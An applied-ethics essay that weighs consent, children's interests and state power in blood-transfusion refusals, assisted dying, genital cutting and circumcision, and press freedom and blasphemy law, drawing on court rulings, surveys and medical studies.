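Jehovah's Witnesses believe the Bible forbids them to accept transfusions of other people's blood. In 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, unconscious after a car crash, to a hospital in Ontario. A nurse found a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, believed she would die without a transfusion and gave her one. She recovered, sued him and won $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990.

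By most people's standards the blood had benefited her, since she was alive, but by her own standards it may have seriously harmed her. DeGrazia and Millum point out that when we call death a harm, we tacitly assume that there is no afterlife. Someone who expects a better existence after death, and fears losing it by disobeying God, can agree with the doctor about everything in her medical chart and still think that the transfusion leaves her worse off. No clinical trial could settle that disagreement, and the court avoided it by asking who had the right to decide.

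An adult's refusal of treatment binds doctors only if it was made freely and covers the situation that arises. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal considered the case of T, a young pregnant woman who had been in a car accident. T was not a Jehovah's Witness, but she refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, who was. She later became critically ill and could no longer be consulted. The judges allowed the transfusion because her mother's influence had undermined her choice and because she had not been choosing with this emergency in mind. They also affirmed that an adult who is able to decide may refuse treatment for reasons that others find irrational, or for no reason at all. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated the rights of Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Witness who had refused blood in writing. Doctors in Madrid had transfused her during emergency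 surgery with permission from a duty judge who had incomplete information about her wishes.

When parents refuse blood for a young child, courts in these countries usually order the transfusion, even if the parents love the child and are as sincere and well informed as Malette was. Adults may refuse blood for themselves because the body and the faith are their own. A four-year-old has not chosen a faith. Her parents decide for her because she can't, and judges let them do so only within the limits of her interests. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a Witness who had taken a girl out to distribute religious magazines, the United States Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children.

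A Jehovah's Witness could object that a judge who orders a transfusion for a child is not neutral, because the judge counts survival as a benefit and ignores the spiritual damage the parents believe the transfusion causes. That is true, though it would be hard to find a ruling that took no position on the question. The judge can reply that the child must survive to be able to accept or reject her parents' religion when she grows up. This gives even someone unsure about the theology a reason to order the transfusion, but it won't persuade parents who are certain.

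Teenagers are harder cases because a child's repetition of her parents' beliefs doesn't become her own conviction at any particular age. In 1990 an English judge ordered a blood transfusion for a boy of 15 with leukaemia who shared his parents' faith and refused the transfusion himself. When he turned 18 he refused again, and he died. In *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009), Canada's Supreme Court considered the case of a girl of 14 whom doctors had transfused under a court order. It upheld the law that allowed the order, but held that judges must give a young person's views more weight as her maturity increases. The law still needs an age at which the presumption about who decides changes, and several nearby ages would have been just as defensible.

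### Asking for help to die

A patient who refuses a blood transfusion usually wants to live, but not if that means accepting the blood. Other patients no longer want to live. The term "assisted dying" covers both prescribing a lethal drug for a patient to take and administering it. In Oregon, a doctor may prescribe the drug to an adult who is expected to die within six months, and the patient takes it themselves. In the Netherlands and Canada, doctors usually inject the drug.

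Defenders of assisted dying often appeal to self-determination. They argue that if Malette could refuse a transfusion and die, a man with terminal cancer should be able to choose the time of his death. Opponents reply that the right to refuse treatment is a right to be left alone, which doesn't entitle anyone to another person's help, and that a doctor who respects a refusal is not trying to kill the patient. Defenders then point to a patient who asks doctors to switch off her ventilator because she wants to die. Most opponents accept that the doctors may do it, even though they have to act and know she will die. Whether that differs morally from giving a lethal injection depends on how much intention should matter, which philosophers have not settled.

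The argument from suffering is about the patient's welfare. If death is a harm because it takes away worthwhile life, a man with only a few weeks of misery left loses nothing worth having by dying now, and may even benefit. DeGrazia and Millum favour a liberal approach to assisted dying, with safeguards. A critic can answer that good palliative care, which treats symptoms rather than the disease, would make most of those weeks bearable. It can't do so for everyone, but records from Oregon suggest that pain is not the usual reason patients ask for help to die. In 2023, doctors there reported that roughly nine in ten patients who died under the state's assisted-dying law had been concerned about losing autonomy, and a similar share about no longer being able to do what made life enjoyable. Only about a third had been concerned about pain or the prospect of it. This weakens the argument from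 physical suffering and strengthens the one from self-determination, unless we count the loss of independence as suffering too.

Neither argument fits existing laws by itself. Self-determination would support helping a healthy adult who is tired of life to die, and relief of suffering would support ending the lives of people in agony who have never asked to die. Legislators generally avoid both results by requiring a voluntary request and a serious medical condition. Critics regard that combination as unstable because self-determination gives a reason to drop the medical requirement, and relief of suffering gives a reason to drop the required request.

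Many opponents of assisted dying also believe that a person's life has value whether or not that person still wants it. Some hold this belief on religious grounds and others on secular ones, for instance because they think that helping a patient die treats his life as if it no longer mattered. A patient who doesn't share the belief can reply that the life is his own. This is a good objection to a law that imposes the belief on him, but a weaker one to a doctor who holds the belief and refuses to take part. Most assisted-dying laws allow doctors to refuse.

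Another worry is that ill, poor or disabled people will ask to die because they feel they are a burden, or because nobody offers them anything better. *Legal physician-assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands* (2007), by Margaret Battin and colleagues, found no evidence that the elderly, the poor, the uninsured, or people with disabilities died this way more often than others did. Only people with AIDS had a raised rate. This is good evidence against the prediction that such laws would mainly kill the disadvantaged. But rich, well-educated patients can also feel pressure, and comparing groups would not detect it. In Oregon, roughly four in ten of those who had an assisted death in 2023 had worried about being a burden on family or carers. Among people who had an assisted death in Canada that year, nearly half of those whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable reported loneliness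 or isolation, compared with about a fifth of the others. Patients may mention loneliness even if it did not determine their choice, so these figures do not show how many people would have chosen differently. They are still a reason to look closely at such requests, and to offer company and care.

Opponents have also predicted that the criteria would widen once a country had accepted the principle, as happened in Canada. Its 2016 law required that the patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court struck down that condition in 2019, and Parliament removed it in 2021. In 2024 Parliament postponed eligibility until March 2027 for people whose only condition is a mental illness. Canada recorded 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, or 5.1% of all deaths, but only 732 of them involved patients whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable.

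In the Netherlands, practice has changed more than the main conditions of the law, which took effect in 2002 and never required a terminal illness. The committees that review each case received 1,882 reports in 2002 and 9,958 in 2024, when assisted deaths made up 5.8% of all deaths. Reports in which the suffering was psychiatric rose from 2 in 2010 to 219 in 2024. Oregon has relaxed its waiting period and residency rule but has kept its six-month limit since 1997, and only around 1% of deaths there are assisted. So widening is possible but not inevitable, and it is an objection only if the added cases are wrong. Someone who thinks a person with decades of untreatable pain has a stronger claim to an assisted death than a person with two weeks to live will see Canada's 2021 change as correcting an unfair rule.

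### Where the law permits it

Doctors may administer a lethal drug to eligible patients in the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Spain, Canada, Colombia, New Zealand and all six Australian states. Switzerland and Austria permit assisted suicide but not administering the drug. About a dozen American states have laws modeled on Oregon's, which require patients to take the drug themselves.

Several of these laws are new. Delaware's governor signed one in May 2025, Illinois's in December 2025 and New York's in February 2026, all for adults expected to die within six months. Uruguay's parliament legalised euthanasia in October 2025 for people with incurable conditions that cause unbearable suffering, whether or not they are close to death. In November 2025, the Australian Capital Territory's law took effect, and Slovenian voters rejected a law that their parliament had passed in July.

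### Two American polls

American opinion on doctor-assisted death appears quite different from one poll to another. Evans and Corichi report that in spring 2025, 63% of American adults had no moral objection to "patients choosing to end their lives with the help of a doctor". Gallup found opinion on "doctor-assisted suicide" nearly evenly split in May 2026.

One likely explanation is the word "suicide". In Gallup's poll, a majority call suicide morally wrong, so the word may make some people disapprove of the doctor's act. But Gallup also asked a year later than Pew and didn't offer the answer "not a moral issue", which Pew includes in its 63%.

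Other questions in the two polls help separate these explanations. The missing answer made little difference to the totals on divorce and homosexuality. In Pew's survey, 60% had no objection to homosexuality, and in Gallup's, 62% called gay or lesbian relations acceptable. On abortion, the figures were 52% in Pew's survey and 49% in Gallup's. On gambling, 70% did not object in Pew's survey and 57% called it acceptable in Gallup's. The year's delay matters more here, because Gallup's figure had fallen by at least six points since 2025.

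The death penalty results cast doubt on the suspicion that the word "suicide" explains the gap on assisted dying. About a third of Pew's respondents called the death penalty morally wrong, so roughly two-thirds did not, while 52% of Gallup's respondents called it acceptable. That gap is about as large as the one on assisted dying, even though both polls used the plain words "the death penalty", so a difference of this size can arise without a loaded term.

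Better evidence comes from two questions the same company asked in May 2013 about what the law should allow. Seventy per cent of Americans would let doctors end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means", but only 51% would let them help a patient in severe pain to "commit suicide". The label wasn't the only difference, since the first question also described the doctor as ending the patient's life and mentioned the family's request. Wording probably explains a good part of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 polls, but measuring how much would require testing each phrase on a random half of the same sample, with the same choice of answers.

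## Genital cutting and circumcision of children

The choice of words affects this case too. The World Health Organization classes every non-medical procedure on a girl's genitals as "female genital mutilation" (FGM). Many of the parents who arrange one call it circumcision, the name nearly everyone uses for the operation on boys. According to *Is Circumcision "Necessary" in Islam?*, no Western organisation has defined the ritual cutting of boys as mutilation, even in its most dangerous forms. "Mutilation" implies an injury and "circumcision" suggests a respectable custom, so anyone asking whether these practices benefit children needs a more neutral word, such as "cutting".

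### Four types of cutting

WHO's *Female genital mutilation* (2025) sorts the procedures on girls into four types. Type 1 removes part or all of the external clitoris, or the fold of skin around it. Type 2 also removes the inner labia, and sometimes the outer ones. Type 3 narrows the vaginal opening with a seal, which a doctor may later have to open so that the woman can give birth. Type 4 includes any other non-medical procedure on a girl's genitals, including a prick that removes no tissue.

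More than 230 million girls and women now alive have undergone genital cutting, according to UNICEF's *Over 230 million girls and women alive today* (2024). About 144 million of them live in Africa, 80 million in Asia and 6 million in the Middle East. The total is 30 million higher than eight years earlier because populations are growing fast where the practice exists, although it has not become more common. In UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), the heads of six United Nations bodies estimate that 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026. They also estimate that the share of girls affected has fallen from one in two to one in three.

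WHO lists severe pain, bleeding and infection among the immediate dangers of cutting girls, and some girls die. Later problems include painful periods, urinary infections, pain during sex, depression and difficult births. The risk rises with the severity of the procedure. In 2006 a WHO study group reported on 28,393 women who gave birth at hospitals in six African countries. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the baby's risk of dying around the time of birth was 15% higher for women with Type 1 cutting than for women who had not been cut, 32% higher for Type 2 and 55% higher for Type 3. The increase for Type 1 could have been due to chance, and the study gave no figure for pricking.

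### What parents hope to gain

Parents who arrange cutting usually think they are doing something good for their daughter. WHO reports that many consider it a necessary part of raising a girl and preparing her for marriage, which can include keeping her a virgin until then and faithful afterwards. Others fear that the community will reject her if she isn't cut. Some believe their religion requires it. Africanews' *'Everything was removed'* (2026) reports the view of Kalipha Dampha, an imam at the Gambia Supreme Islamic Council, that everything in Islam is based on cleanliness and that this includes circumcision for both sexes.

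Where uncut girls risk rejection, it is hard to say what a cut girl's condition should be compared with. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie likened genital cutting to foot-binding in China. A family that stopped foot-binding alone would have ruined its daughters' chances of marriage, even though all families would have been better off if they had stopped together. Reformers therefore persuaded families to pledge jointly that they would neither bind their daughters' feet nor let their sons marry women with bound feet. If genital cutting works the same way, a mother can be right that her daughter will fare better with it than as the only uncut girl in the village, even if campaigners are also right that all the girls there would fare better without it.

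Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues tested this account in Senegal and the Gambia in 2011 and found that marriage was seldom the main concern. Cutting mattered more for a young woman's acceptance by older women, whose support she would need in her husband's household. Families still have a reason to wait for one another to stop, but reformers have to persuade grandmothers as well as the parents of future husbands.

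### Circumcision of boys

Circumcision removes the foreskin, and between 30% and 40% of the world's men have undergone it. Jews circumcise boys on the eighth day of life as the sign of a covenant with God. Most Muslims also circumcise boys, at ages that vary by place. The Qur'an does not mention the practice, and legal schools differ over whether it is obligatory or only recommended. Among the Xhosa of South Africa, it is part of becoming a man. Many American parents choose it out of habit or for health rather than for religious reasons.

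The best evidence of a health benefit comes from three trials in Africa. Researchers randomly assigned HIV-negative volunteers to immediate circumcision or to a control group that could be circumcised later, then counted new HIV infections.

| Trial | Men | New infections, circumcised | New infections, control | Estimated reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Farm, South Africa (2005) | 3,274 | 20 | 49 | 60% |
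| Kisumu, Kenya (2007) | 2,784 | 22 | 47 | 53% |
| Rakai, Uganda (2007) | 4,996 | 22 | 45 | 51% |

Monitors stopped all three trials early because the benefit was already clear. Stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect, but the three trials, in different countries, gave similar results, and later follow-up in Kenya and Uganda found that the protection lasted for years. In Kisumu, 4.2% of the control group and 2.1% of the circumcised men caught HIV within two years, so about 48 circumcisions prevented one infection. Where men seldom catch HIV from women, halving the risk would prevent very few infections. The volunteers were men and older teenagers who had agreed to the operation, so the trials are much better evidence for offering circumcision to people like them than for performing it on a baby.

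In the Ugandan trial, 3.6% of the operations led to moderate or severe complications, all of which doctors treated successfully. In a 2010 review of studies of children, Helen Weiss and colleagues found a typical complication rate of 1.5% in infants and about 6% in older boys, with serious problems rare in both. Those figures mostly describe operations by trained practitioners. *Is Circumcision “Necessary” in Islam?* reports that traditional Xhosa circumcision has a high rate of permanent injury and death.

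### The Gambia's ban

About 73% of Gambian women aged 15 to 49 have undergone cutting, which the country banned in 2015. Offenders face up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 50,000 dalasi (about €580), or life imprisonment if the girl dies, according to the German newspaper taz in *Genitalverstümmelung in Gambia*. Yet the courts convicted nobody until 2023, when they fined three women 15,000 dalasi for cutting eight baby girls. An imam, Abdoulie Fatty, publicly paid the fine. The Supreme Islamic Council then issued a religious ruling that Islam requires the practice, according to The Standard's *The Gambia at risk of rolling back anti-FGM laws* (2026).

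In March 2024 Almameh Gibba, a member of parliament, introduced a bill to repeal Gambia's ban on female genital cutting. He said that cutting preserved religious purity and that the ban was a Western conspiracy against Africa. At first only five of 53 members voted against the bill. By July, after months of campaigning by survivors and women's groups, 35 voted to keep the ban and 17 to drop it, with two abstentions.

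Gibba and several religious leaders then went to the Supreme Court, claiming that the ban violates their constitutional rights to religion and culture. allAfrica's *West Africa* describes the evidence of one of their witnesses, a prominent Muslim leader, who testified that female circumcision is harmless and belongs to Islam. When a lawyer asked about two babies who had died, he answered that such deaths are God's will. He also said that the practice has the benefit of reducing women's sexual desire, which could be a problem for men. His support did not depend on his claim that cutting is harmless, and the only benefit he mentioned was partly for men.

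The government opened its defence in July 2026. allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reports that a parliamentary official testified that the ban had gone through every required stage. The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026) reports that Mustapha Bittaye, the chief medical director of a teaching hospital, linked cutting to infections, difficult births and the deaths of mothers. The constitution lets people practise their traditions only if they respect the rights and freedoms of others, so the ruling depends largely on whether the judges count a baby girl as one of those others or as someone whose parents may still decide her religion. In October 2026 the judges had not said when they would rule, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers was standing in December's presidential election. If the plaintiffs win, the Gambia could become the first country to remove such a ban.

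### A ritual nick and a circumcision in Cologne

In April 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, published a statement opposing every form of cutting girls that carried a risk of physical or psychological harm. But it suggested that the law might allow doctors to offer a "ritual nick", a prick that removes no tissue, so that parents would not take their daughters abroad for something worse. The Academy observed that a nick is much less extensive than the circumcision of a newborn boy. Campaigners were appalled that doctors might perform any version of the ritual, and the Academy withdrew the statement about a month later. In 2012 it said that the health benefits of circumcising newborn boys outweigh the risks, though not by enough to recommend it for all of them.

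The same year, a regional court in Cologne considered the case of a doctor who had circumcised a four-year-old Muslim boy at his parents' request. The boy bled afterwards and needed hospital treatment, although the doctor had made no error. The judges ruled that the circumcision was bodily harm and that the boy's right to bodily integrity outweighed his parents' rights. They acquitted the doctor because the law had been unclear. Jewish and Muslim groups protested against what they called an unprecedented intrusion on religious communities, according to *Medicalized Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*.

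Germany's parliament responded in December 2012 with a law that lets parents have a son circumcised without a medical reason if the operation meets medical standards and does not endanger his welfare. A trained religious circumciser may perform it in the boy's first six months. Nine months later Germany created a separate crime of mutilating a girl's or woman's genitals, to which a parent's consent is no defence.

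### The consistency argument

The philosopher Brian Earp, the best-known critic of this difference, argues in *Female genital mutilation (FGM) and male circumcision* that nobody should remove any part of a child's genitals, whatever the child's sex, without an urgent medical reason. He starts with the mildest procedures, such as pricking a girl's genitals, which removes no tissue, whereas circumcision removes healthy tissue. If pricking a girl is wrong because it injures her, circumcising a boy seems at least as wrong, and if it is wrong because she can't consent, a baby boy can't consent either.

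Consistency alone does not determine which rule to change. In 2016 two American gynaecologists, Kavita Shah Arora and Allan Jacobs, accepted the comparison and concluded that governments should tolerate a nick and other female procedures that do no lasting harm. Earp reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Genital Modifications in Prepubescent Minors*, the Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity (2024) notes a near-universal consensus in the Global North that clinicians may not cut a healthy girl's genitals without her consent. It grounds this rule in respect for the child's body and her future choices, and applies the same reasoning to boys and to intersex children, whose sex characteristics do not fit the usual definitions of male or female.

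People often justify treating girls and boys differently by saying that cutting girls is far more severe, and in practice it usually is. Most Gambian girls undergo Type 2, and The Standard gives the share with the more severe Type 3 as 17%. But the difference between typical cases does not explain why the law should forbid a prick and allow a circumcision. Supporters of a total ban have a practical reason. *The Applicability of Behaviour Change in Intervention Programmes* describes how campaigners avoided separating mild forms from severe ones for fear of seeming to condone the mild ones. WHO's guidelines, reviewed in *Gender equality and human rights approaches to female genital mutilation*, also hold that doctors who perform cutting help to perpetuate it. This is a reasonable ground for treating girls and boys differently, since allowing a mild form of male circumcision does not usually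 help a much worse one persist. But it justifies banning the prick because of what might follow, and does not show that a prick is itself a mutilation.

Others distinguish the practices by purpose, saying that people cut girls to control their sexuality, which expresses women's lower status, while circumcision welcomes a boy into a community. The testimony in the Gambian court about women's desire supports this view. But the reasons for the two practices overlap. The imam Dampha says both are for cleanliness, and in the nineteenth century British and American doctors recommended circumcision to stop boys from masturbating. *Do the Benefits of Male Circumcision Outweigh the Risks?*, also by Earp, adds that some communities cut girls for reasons unrelated to sexual control. The argument from purpose is therefore strong against sealing a girl to guarantee her virginity, but weak against parents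 who want the same small ceremony for a daughter as for a son.

Medical benefit is the remaining difference. *Recommendation by a law body to ban infant male circumcision* argues that circumcision benefits boys medically and that waiting has disadvantages. Surgery is safer soon after birth, and a man circumcised at 18 has missed years of protection against urinary infections and possibly some against sexually transmitted ones. These disadvantages are real but usually small. By the American Academy of Pediatrics' figures, doctors would have to circumcise about 100 boys to prevent one urinary infection, which antibiotics can normally treat. Protection against HIV matters more, but only once a boy becomes sexually active, and by then he may be old enough to have his own opinion about being circumcised.

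Earp also questions whether benefit is what people really care about. He asks us to suppose that removing part of a healthy girl's labia lowered her risk of infection. This is biologically plausible, and people in some countries that practise cutting already believe it, but Western laws forbid the research that could test it. Few opponents of FGM would change their minds if a study found such a benefit. If they wouldn't, a lack of health benefits can't be their main reason for opposing it, and some benefit can't be enough to justify circumcising boys.

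A better reply to Earp appeals to parents' authority to make many lasting decisions for their children, including about diet, language, schooling and religion. For an observant Jewish family, waiting until the boy is 18 would break the commandment to circumcise him on the eighth day. When a judge orders a blood transfusion against the parents' wishes, the child might otherwise die, but a competent circumcision very rarely endangers a boy's life. Earp can answer that none of the other decisions removes part of the child's body, and that a man who wishes he had a foreskin cannot get it back. How much this counts depends on how much a person's body matters compared with having a place in a tradition from birth. Secular liberals and observant parents often weigh these in opposite ways, and each view can be consistent.

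The argument from consent also has implications that many Western opponents of FGM do not intend. It applies to operations to reduce the labia of minors, which *“FGM” vs. female “cosmetic” surgeries* points out that thousands of Western minors have had. The paper also notes that English law on FGM covers adult women as well as girls, a restriction that needs some justification other than protecting people too young to consent.

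### What further studies could settle

Several of these disputes depend on non-moral facts. Larger studies could show whether Type 1 makes births more dangerous, whether circumcision reduces sexual sensation, and whether families who were offered a nick would accept it in place of something worse. The answer to the last question could change minds about the American proposal. Some people who reject every form in principle might still permit the nick if it spared girls more severe cutting, while people who care only about harm would have reason to oppose it if it merely made the whole practice respectable.

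Doctors who read the same research on circumcising boys reach different conclusions. In 2010 the Royal Dutch Medical Association held that non-medical circumcision conflicts with a child's right to autonomy and physical integrity. In 2012 its American counterparts judged that the benefits outweigh the risks. They disagree partly about how large the benefits are. But the Dutch objection would still apply if the benefit were modest, and an observant Muslim father would not give up circumcision if it had no health benefit. Earp warns in Practical Ethics' *Does Female Genital Mutilation Have Health Benefits?* that people who reduce the question to benefits and risks miss questions of value like these.

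### Critics within the communities

*Outpatients' Perspectives on Problems and Needs Related to Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* reports from Somaliland that some people from communities that cut girls regard outside criticism as cultural imperialism and ask what authority a foreigner has to condemn their rituals. This objection assumes that the disagreement is between the community and outsiders, but in the Gambia, many of those who want to keep the ban are Muslim parents whose own daughters have been cut.

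Adama Baldeh lives in Gambia's Upper River Region, where 97% of women have undergone genital cutting. He refused to believe campaigners when they first told him about the dangers. His daughter Bintou was cut at three weeks old, and when her periods began, the pain was so bad that he had to take her to hospital every month. A doctor told him that the cutting was the cause. His wife had suffered similar pain and thought it was normal. AP's *Meet Gambia’s fathers fighting against female genital cutting* describes how he joined one of more than 30 fathers' clubs that campaign against the practice, and how he refused to let anyone cut his granddaughter. Period pain is common among women everywhere, so one case cannot prove the cause, but the family's change of mind shows that their support had rested partly on a belief about health. A street vendor told AP that people must follow in their ancestors'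 footsteps, and medical evidence alone would give him little reason to change his mind.

UNICEF estimates that two-thirds of people in the African and Middle Eastern countries where female genital cutting occurs oppose it. This is weaker evidence of dissent than it sounds, because those countries include many ethnic groups that have never practised it, and people may hesitate to tell an interviewer that they support something illegal. The practice's educated defenders include Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist from a Sierra Leonean family who chose to undergo initiation as an adult and has written that outsiders exaggerate the harm. Her account is a good reason to doubt that every woman experiences cutting as an injury, but it gives less support to cutting babies, who have not chosen it.

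Some people also dissent from the circumcision of boys. Some Jewish parents hold a naming ceremony without a circumcision, and Muslim scholars have long disagreed about how binding the duty is. Anyone who defined "beneficial" by deferring to "the culture" would have to decide whose judgement counts, and sometimes even members of the same family disagree. Aminata Cham, whose story appears in allAfrica's *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM*, was cut as a small child and later had difficult births. She persuaded her husband that none of their four daughters should be cut. She took the girls to school herself and fetched them as soon as lessons ended, because she was afraid to leave them alone with her own mother.

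## Free media and the limits on what may be published

Most people in most countries want newspapers and broadcasters to be free to report the news without government censorship. Article 19 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media". The Declaration did not bind states, but they later adopted a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, with its own version of the article, according to Freedex, a website about the law of free expression. By 2011, 167 states had joined the treaty (UN News, 2011). It lets them restrict expression by law where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Governments that agree about the right can therefore still disagree about what they may ban.

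### How much people value a free press

*Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pew surveys in 35 countries. Pew questioned more than 40,000 adults in 34 of them between January and May 2024, and Americans in early 2025. Medians of 61% and 23%, respectively, said it was very important and somewhat important that the media could report the news without state censorship.

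The share of people who called a free press "very important" ranged from 89% in Greece to 43% in India and 40% in Singapore. But 85% of Singaporeans called it at least somewhat important, compared with 97% of Greeks, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how much it matters. The share who said a free press was not too important or not important at all was highest in Kenya, at 35%, though 64% of Kenyans still thought it mattered.

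In the 22 countries that Pew surveyed in 2015, 2019 and 2024, the median share of people calling a free press very important rose from 56% to 64% and then slipped to 62%. In Turkey the share rose from 45% to 71%. Between the first and last surveys, the Turkish government closed more than a hundred media outlets after a failed coup. Losing press freedom may have made people value it more. In Brazil the share fell from 71% to 62%.

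Far fewer people think they already have a free press. A median of 28% said their country's media were completely free to report the news. Only 12% of Greeks thought so, compared with 47% of Indians. These answers aren't a reliable measure of press freedom, because they depend heavily on whether people support the government. In Turkey, 40% of the government's supporters called the media completely free, but only 7% of other Turks did. After the American presidency changed hands in 2025, the share of Republicans who thought their media were completely free rose from 29% to 42%, and the share of Democrats fell from 38% to 25%, while the national figure stayed at 33%.

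### What a free press is supposed to do

The usual argument for free media is that people who abuse power try to hide it, and journalists who don't need an official's permission can expose the abuse. If they get something wrong, a rival can correct them. Voters then know enough to remove bad rulers, and rulers who expect this behave better.

Each step is a claim about effects, which researchers can test. But they can't test all of the argument this way, because someone may think a government wrongs its citizens by deciding what they may read, even if the censored newspapers would have changed nothing.

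There is good evidence that press exposure prompts governments to act in some settings. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992 and found that, when harvests failed or floods destroyed crops, state governments gave out more food and relief where more people bought newspapers. States with many newspaper readers also differ in other ways. Besley and Burgess adjusted for several of these, but because newspapers were not assigned at random, other differences may explain part of the result.

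A lottery in Brazil came closer to an experiment. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities at random, audited their use of federal money and released the findings to the media. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. Voters were less likely to re-elect a corrupt mayor when the audit came out before the election, and the difference was larger in places with a local radio station.

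Evidence that information affects voting more generally is weaker. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries, in which non-partisan groups gave voters information about how their politicians had performed. The researchers found no overall effect on how people voted. The groups mostly used leaflets, videos and text messages, which may have less influence than a local station that discusses a scandal for weeks. A free press can therefore help voters punish corruption, but providing information is not enough by itself to change votes.

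Media can also do enormous harm. In 1994 the Rwandan station RTLM urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours and broadcast the names of people to hunt down. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the signal with villages behind hills that blocked it, and attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. Other researchers think the effect was smaller. Even if they are right, telling people whom to murder is clearly harmful, and defenders of free media generally accept that governments may stop such broadcasts.

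John Stuart Mill drew a similar line. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying this to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. A free press will also publish much that is false, cruel or pointless, and its defenders don't have to find any benefit in that material. They can argue that letting officials remove it does more harm in the long run, because officials will remove some good material too. A reader could accept this argument and still think that a particular drawing should never have appeared.

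### Twelve drawings of Muhammad

On 30 September 2005 the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten printed twelve cartoons under the headline "The Face of Muhammad". Its culture editor, Flemming Rose, had invited illustrators to draw the prophet after hearing that artists were afraid to. The best-known cartoon showed Muhammad wearing a turban shaped like a bomb. Another showed him walking through a desert with a donkey. A third showed a schoolboy called Muhammad, who had written on a blackboard that the paper's editors were reactionary provocateurs.

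Many Muslims object to any picture of the prophet, and many more took the bomb in one cartoon as an accusation that their religion was violent. Ambassadors from eleven countries asked to meet the Danish prime minister, who declined. Early in 2006 protesters burned Danish diplomatic buildings in Damascus and Beirut, and more than a hundred people died in riots in several countries. The newspaper apologised for giving offence but not for publishing the cartoons.

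American law would protect all twelve cartoons. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally, the Supreme Court ruled that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The drawing of the man with a bomb in his turban contains no call to action. The riots came four months later, and the rioters were people who hated the drawings. Offending believers would not be sufficient grounds for punishment either, since the same court struck down New York's power to ban "sacrilegious" films in 1952. Yet most large American newspapers chose not to reprint the cartoons. An editor can believe that publishing something is legal but would do more harm than good.

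Publishing the bomb cartoon would be a capital crime under Pakistan's blasphemy law. Section 295-C of the penal code covers anyone who defiles the name of Muhammad in words or pictures, or by insinuation. The section does not mention intent, so the editor could not easily defend himself by saying he wanted a debate about self-censorship. The drawing of the donkey is closer to borderline, because a judge would have to decide whether a respectful picture can defile a name.

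Denmark also had a blasphemy law at the time, with a maximum sentence of four months for publicly mocking a religious community's beliefs or worship. The director of public prosecutions decided in 2006 not to charge anyone over the cartoons. He thought the bomb could be a comment on terrorists who kill in the name of Islam. But he said the newspaper was wrong to claim that Danish law gave believers no protection from mockery. Two countries with blasphemy laws could therefore treat the same drawing in opposite ways, because the Danish prosecutor considered what it contributed to public debate, while the other country's law leaves little room to do so.

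The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, rejected blasphemy laws in a 2011 comment, except those that target advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, according to Religion Dispatches' *United Nations Affirms the Human Right to Blaspheme*. The UN secretary-general repeated in 2024 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024). The journal article *Justifying blasphemy laws* questions whether the committee's position is legitimate. One reason for doubt is that the Covenant allows limits that protect public morals, and in many countries those morals are religious. Pew counted 79 countries and territories with blasphemy laws in 2019, many of them parties to the Covenant.

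### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights has tried to apply a single right to free expression across countries with different moral standards. It allows a state to restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Countries that accept this test may disagree about what is necessary. Where their moral standards differ, the court leaves them some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation. The judges then decide whether the national authorities had good enough reasons for banning a publication, not whether they would have banned it themselves.

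The leading case also began with a Danish publication, *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren that included frank advice on sex. In 1971 London police seized more than a thousand copies of the English edition, and a court fined its publisher, Richard Handyside, £50 for obscenity. The book circulated freely in Denmark and most other European countries. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But it found no common European view of morals and thought that British authorities knew British conditions better than an international court could, so it upheld the fine by thirteen votes to one.

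Later judges extended this reasoning to religion. In 1985 the Otto-Preminger-Institut, a small cinema in Innsbruck, planned to show a satirical film in which God is senile, Christ is feeble-minded, and both join Mary in asking the Devil to punish humanity with syphilis. The cinema admitted only people aged 17 or over and announced what the film was about. Austrian authorities seized the film before the first showing. The court upheld the seizure in 1994 by six votes to three, noting that 87% of people in the Tyrol were Catholic and that the authorities had acted to keep religious peace there. The dissenting judges answered that anyone who saw the film would have bought a ticket after fair warning.

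Their objection is a good one. If the harm is the distress of watching a film that insults one's faith, the cinema had already prevented most of it. The Austrian authorities therefore had to count the distress of knowing that other people were watching. A rule that protects believers from that distress gives a large majority a lot of power over what a minority may see.

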